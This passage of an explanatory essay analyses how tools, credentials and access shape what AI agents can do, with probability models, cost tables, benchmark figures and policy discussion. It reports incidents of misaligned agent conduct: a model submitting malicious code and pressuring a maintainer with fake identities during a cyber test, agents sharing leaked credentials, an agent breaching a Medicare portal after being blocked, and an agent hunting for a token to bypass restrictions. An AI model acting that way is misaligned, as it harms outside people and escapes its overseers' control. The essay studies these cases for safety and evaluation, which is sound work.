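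The conditions of these trials could bias the results in either direction. Andon Labs covers the losses, guarantees wages and steps in when something goes badly wrong, so the worst mistakes may never happen. But Claudius also dealt with customers who were trying to break it, which is unusual for an office vending machine. Publicity also complicates the results. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the company that runs it, and odd mistakes attract more coverage than routine orders.

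A typical company would also give an agent a narrower job than running everything, such as reordering stock within a budget. Of these trials, the second phase of Project Vend came closest to that arrangement and had the best financial results. An ordinary business could easily copy its compulsory checks and human purchasers, though they would take up some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

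More varied evidence may come from Pion, a platform that Andon Labs began offering to outsiders through a waiting list in September 2026. Pion gives agents email, a telephone, banking, a browser and a computer, so that owners can have them run their businesses. Unlike Andon Labs, many of these owners will need their businesses to make money.

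## How far new actions close the gap between knowing and causing

The agent that ran the Stockholm café had money, wholesaler accounts and a tool for placing orders, but it still ordered bread too late on some days. Another wholesaler account would not have fixed this. Writing the five conditions for an intended effect as a calculation makes it easier to see when a new tool would help.

### The five conditions as a product

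Take one attempt at one effect, such as putting a finished website online. Let K stand for the model knowing how to do it, R for the agent having a tool that reaches the right system, and A for the agent holding a credential that authorises the action. X stands for correct execution by the agent and the service, and S for the effect standing because nobody blocks or undoes it. The chance of success is then:

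```
P(effect) = P(K) × P(R | K) × P(A | K, R) × P(X | K, R, A) × P(S | K, R, A, X)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(X | K, R, A) is the chance of correct execution when the model knows what to do and the agent has both the tool and the credential. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even when the conditions influence one another.

If a new tool raises reach and changes nothing else, the chance of success rises by the increase in reach multiplied by the other four factors. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on those four:

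| Task and new tool | K | R, before → after | A | X | S | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a finished website online, with a hosting tool | 0.95 | 0 → 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% → 77% |
| Buy a television, with a shop's own tool added to a browser | 0.95 | 0.90 → 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 44% → 49% |
| Run an unfamiliar experiment, with a laboratory tool | 0.90 | 0 → 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0% → 4% |
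| Move money at a bank that bars outside agents, with a payment tool | 0.95 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% → 0% |

The hosting tool gives the agent the only thing it was missing. The laboratory tool also gives the agent guaranteed access to equipment it could not use before, but few attempts at an unfamiliar experiment succeed even with that access. In the trial with novices, about one participant in twenty completed the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. The bank tool achieves nothing because the agent still lacks permission.

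A tool often changes several factors at once. A courier's API that rejects a collection date that has already passed lets the model correct its mistake, which improves execution as well as reach. A funded stablecoin wallet gives an agent authority to use many services. Wider reach can also lower the average rate of correct execution, because an agent with access to many more shops will come across more confusing ones.

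### A shopping agent's chances

Reported figures for two of the factors allow a rough example. About half of the large retailers and popular brands in Human Forward's check refuse AI assistants, as 凤凰网 reports, and models passed 57.2% of the runs in Visa's shopping test. Setting every other factor to 1 gives:

```
0.5 × 0.572 ≈ 0.29
```

An agent sent to a random large shop would therefore buy the right thing about 29% of the time. This estimate is only illustrative because it assumes that the two figures are independent, but shops that admit agents may also have clearer product pages, which would make success more likely. It also assumes that half of the websites account for half of all purchases, and it leaves out failures at the checkout, which Visa's test did not cover.

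With these numbers, admitting agents to every shop would raise the agent's chance of success from 29% to 57%, while perfect choices at the shops that already admit agents would raise it to 50%. Access looks like the more valuable improvement only if the customer insists on one shop. Suppose three shops sell the same television, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of admitting agents. The chance that at least one admits them is 87.5%, which brings the agent's chance of success to 50% without either improvement. Opening the remaining shops would then add only 7 percentage points, compared with 37 from perfect choices.

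Refusals therefore matter most for things that only one company sells, such as a seat on a particular flight, while the model's judgement matters more for widely available goods. Neither explains on its own why agents made fewer than 1% of online purchases over the holiday weekend, because both matter only once somebody asks an agent to buy something.

Opening more shops to agents would also lead to more wrong purchases. In about 23% of Visa's runs, the model failed the task but still bought something. At that rate, about 12% of requests would end in a wrong purchase if half the shops were open, and about 23% if all of them were.

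### When an agent can do more than its model understands

An agent can cause an accident without knowing what its action will do. At PocketOS, the model guessed wrongly about what the deletion would affect, but the token worked, the request was correctly formatted and nothing blocked it. Every condition except knowledge was met, at least until Railway recovered the data.

An agent could cause more than its model can correctly describe, which is the reverse of the usual gap between knowing and causing. Giving the agent more reach or authority, or improving its execution, can widen this reverse gap. Narrow credentials and confirmation steps reduce accidents, but they also prevent some useful work.

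A simple formula gives the expected damage:

```
expected damage = calls × error rate × average cost of an error × share nobody can undo
```

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to edit customers' orders. A year later, it switches to a model that makes half as many errors per call, and gives the agent five times as much work. It then lets the agent pay suppliers by bank transfer too:

| Stage | Calls a month | Error rate | Errors | Average cost | Cannot be undone | Expected loss |
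|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model edits orders | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | £80 | 10% | £800 |
| Better model edits more orders | 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 | £80 | 10% | £2,000 |
| Better model also pays suppliers | 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 | £400 | 30% | £30,000 |

The model has become twice as reliable, but the expected loss is 37.5 times as high. Most of the increase comes from the payment tool, which multiplies the loss by 15. The wholesaler could delay each transfer for a day so that staff can cancel mistakes. If this brought the irreversible share back to 10%, the expected loss would fall to £10,000.

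Figures for the formula are hard to find. Anthropic judged 0.8% of agents' tool calls to be irreversible, but the formula uses the share of errors that are irreversible, which could be higher or lower. Multiplying averages also understates the loss if the most damaging errors are the hardest to undo, as may well be the case with payments.

Average losses can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Many agents run on the same few models, and Stein warns that a fault in one widely used model would spread to every agent built on it. If 1,000 firms each have an expected loss of £800 a month, their combined expected loss is £800,000 a month, whether or not their errors are connected. If the errors are unconnected, the actual total will usually be fairly close to that. If they all come from a shared fault, there might be no losses for eleven months and £9.6 million in the twelfth.

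Stein also describes harms that arise only when many agents act at once, such as withdrawals that leave a bank short of cash or calls that tie up emergency lines. Stein considers these structural risks mostly theoretical so far.

### Is access the main limit?

Companies that sell agents access to services have reason to emphasise the importance of access. Cloudflare, for example, presented missing accounts and credentials as the obstacle for coding agents. Stein's argument about risk also centres on access: "Tools define an AI agent's action space." A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot transfer the user's money.

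This position is clearly right for any single action, because the product is zero when the agent cannot reach the service. It explains much less well what holds agents back in general. If access were usually the main obstacle, agents should start using new services soon after they appear. But of the addresses in Coinbase's catalogue that had received any payment, half had earned less than $4. The agents running Andon Labs' shop and café had most of the tools a manager would need, yet both businesses lost money.

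Meta's Muse is better evidence that access matters, because it could use shops' ordinary web pages and soon placed most of the agent orders on Forter's network. Stein doesn't claim that access is the main limit on useful work, and writes that a large action space "does not itself constitute harm".

### Reliability, trust and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Those technologies changed economies profoundly but took decades, partly because businesses had to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They expect adoption to depend on how fast people and institutions change, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

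Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A more capable model doesn't automatically gain more power, because people decide what it may control. In terms of the five conditions, they mostly expect the limits to be in authority, execution and whether the effect stands.

Much of the evidence on shops, banks and industrial equipment fits their view. JPMorgan Chase could already let outside agents operate customers' accounts, and a better payment API won't change its decision not to. Muse has grown rapidly, but most of its users don't shop with it, so its growth is probably not a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that many people have tried chatbots, but that chatbot use accounted for a small share of working hours.

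Their argument also relies on agents being unreliable, but that is changing quickly. The best evidence comes from a benchmark of paid freelance work that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 23 fields, including animation. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project.

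An agent attempts the whole project, and three evaluators compare its work with a professional's and judge whether it falls short of, meets or exceeds the standard. The project counts as automated if most of them judge that the work meets or exceeds the standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on this measure.

The agent needs little from the outside world, since no shop has to admit it and no bank has to approve a payment. The scores therefore mostly reflect knowledge and execution. The July figures below come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*:

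| Model | Published | Projects automated | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% each | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of this improvement came from better scaffolding, the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools. The Center for AI Safety upgraded the scaffolding for the models it tested in July.

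Long projects magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose each project had 20 stages and one serious error at any stage ruined it. An agent that completed 2.5% of projects would be getting each stage right about 83% of the time, and one that completed 41.3% would be getting each stage right about 96% of the time. If agents keep improving at individual stages, the number of whole projects they can complete could keep rising fast.

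This weakens any forecast that relies on agents remaining unreliable for many years, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to advance faster than adoption. Adoption now depends heavily on how reliable an agent has to be before people use it. A client can reject a bad animation and lose little, so an agent that succeeds 41% of the time may already be worth trying, but operators of a water system could not accept a similar success rate for changes in pressure.

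Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to have a commercial reason to avoid poorly controlled AI, because its mistakes are expensive. That incentive hasn't always been enough. Many Claude Code users, for example, let it run almost anything without asking permission. The incentive is weaker when someone else bears the losses, which is one reason for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor support rules that help organisations keep control of AI.

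### Do browsers make dedicated APIs secondary?

When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, it said it was teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a specific tool for each task. If an agent can use any program designed for people, a dedicated API may seem convenient but unnecessary. Usage has moved toward general computer use, both in MCP downloads and in agents' orders on Forter's network.

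A browser increases an agent's reach for every service that has a web page, so a new API for one of those services adds little reach. It may still improve other factors. For example, an API can return a clear error when an input is wrong, accept a token that covers only one purchase, or check a signed record of what the customer approved. A browser agent has to interpret a page designed for people, often using the user's full login, and the page may contain planted instructions.

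Amazon has blocked browser agents, so an agent that can operate a website may not be allowed to use it. Many machines have no web page. Agents now depend less on dedicated APIs to reach online services, but these APIs are still important for controlling what agents do there.

### A cyber test that affected real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents that had to find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

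AISI had given the agents internet access to download software for the task, so they did not break out of a closed environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI explains that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone outside AISI.

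Access alone doesn't explain the incident, however, because nothing similar happened in the other 112 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The difference suggests that the models' conduct mattered, although there were few runs. Faulty instructions also contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

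Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations to study the model's reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They report that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

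This differs from the deletion at PocketOS, where the model had guessed wrongly about the effect. Mythos 5 could often answer correctly about the harm but attacked anyway. The product of five conditions assumes that the agent attempts the action, so estimating the risk of a harmful action also requires multiplying by the chance that the agent tries it.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. An agent can therefore gain access that its operator didn't grant.

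The main protection in the most serious case was the maintainer's judgement. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

According to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, the second case began in June, when OpenAI researchers used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. After websites repeatedly blocked the agent, it tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

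Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare portal, it exploited a weakness that required no private account or password. It read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted data.

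Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But the incident matters beyond its direct effects because an agent wrote to a government server during a task that only involved finding information, which shows that a label such as "perception" is unreliable for an agent with general internet access.

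Internet access and the weakness in the portal made the breach possible. But the researchers had not asked for a breach, and when websites blocked the agent, it could have stopped and reported that the data were not public. The model also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, though it is unclear whether those would have prevented the breach.

The case also complicates the third condition, which requires a credential that authorises the action. The agent had no authority to read the non-public files, but the server gave it access anyway. A harmful action can succeed without permission if the system accepts the request. A model that is better at finding weaknesses can sometimes act without a credential, so withholding credentials protects a system only if the system enforces its own rules.

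Nobody noticed what the agent was doing at the time, so nobody stopped it or limited the effects. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the BBC it learned of the breach in August while reviewing misaligned model activity. The agent had finished almost two months earlier. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and its staff saw the email about a day and a half later. They could delete a test file, but nobody could undo the agent's reading of the non-public data.

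### What a test result covers

A test of an agent measures the model together with the tools, instructions and safeguards it has at the time. In Berman and colleagues' robot study, adding a small tool for locating objects made a model about five times as successful. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 without internet access, the result would have been poor evidence of how the model treats real strangers.

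Testers can also be mistaken about an agent's access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some tests that also had internet access. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar severity. Testers therefore need to check what the agent can actually reach, rather than rely only on a list of the tools they meant to provide.

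Testing every combination of tools is impractical, because twenty optional tools can be combined in more than a million ways, before counting different credentials or spending limits. Testers can instead try the widest access that users are likely to grant, and test again when a developer adds a new kind of action or removes an approval step. This can still miss behavior that appears only with narrower access, because an agent with fewer tools may look for a way around the restriction, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token.

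Realistic tests also carry risks. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

A fully simulated test is safer but harder to interpret, because a model that attacks simulated people might not attack real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, which supports this advice because a model could make the same mistake outside a test.

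### Affordances in the EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with these questions in its chapter on safety and security. The chapter is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

The code distinguishes between a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances, which include its configuration and the context in which people use it. Affordances also include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure. The code groups these with other sources of risk, such as the level of human oversight and the number of users.

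Skill in using tools counts as a capability, so for a browser agent, a company has to consider both how well the model operates websites and which websites it can reach. In the AISI test, Mythos 5's skill at cyberattacks was a capability, its willingness to target real people was a propensity, and its internet access was an affordance.

Companies that sign the code agree to test their models with tools equivalent to those they expect users to have. They also agree to update their risk assessment if they have reason to believe it no longer justifies the model's risks. The code cites access to additional tools as an example of a change that could require an update.

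That commitment is easiest to apply to tools that the company provides itself. Users can connect a model to an MCP server that did not exist when the company tested the model, and the server may later add new actions without changing its name. The company initially decides which of these changes are large enough to require another assessment, but it may know little about what its users have connected.
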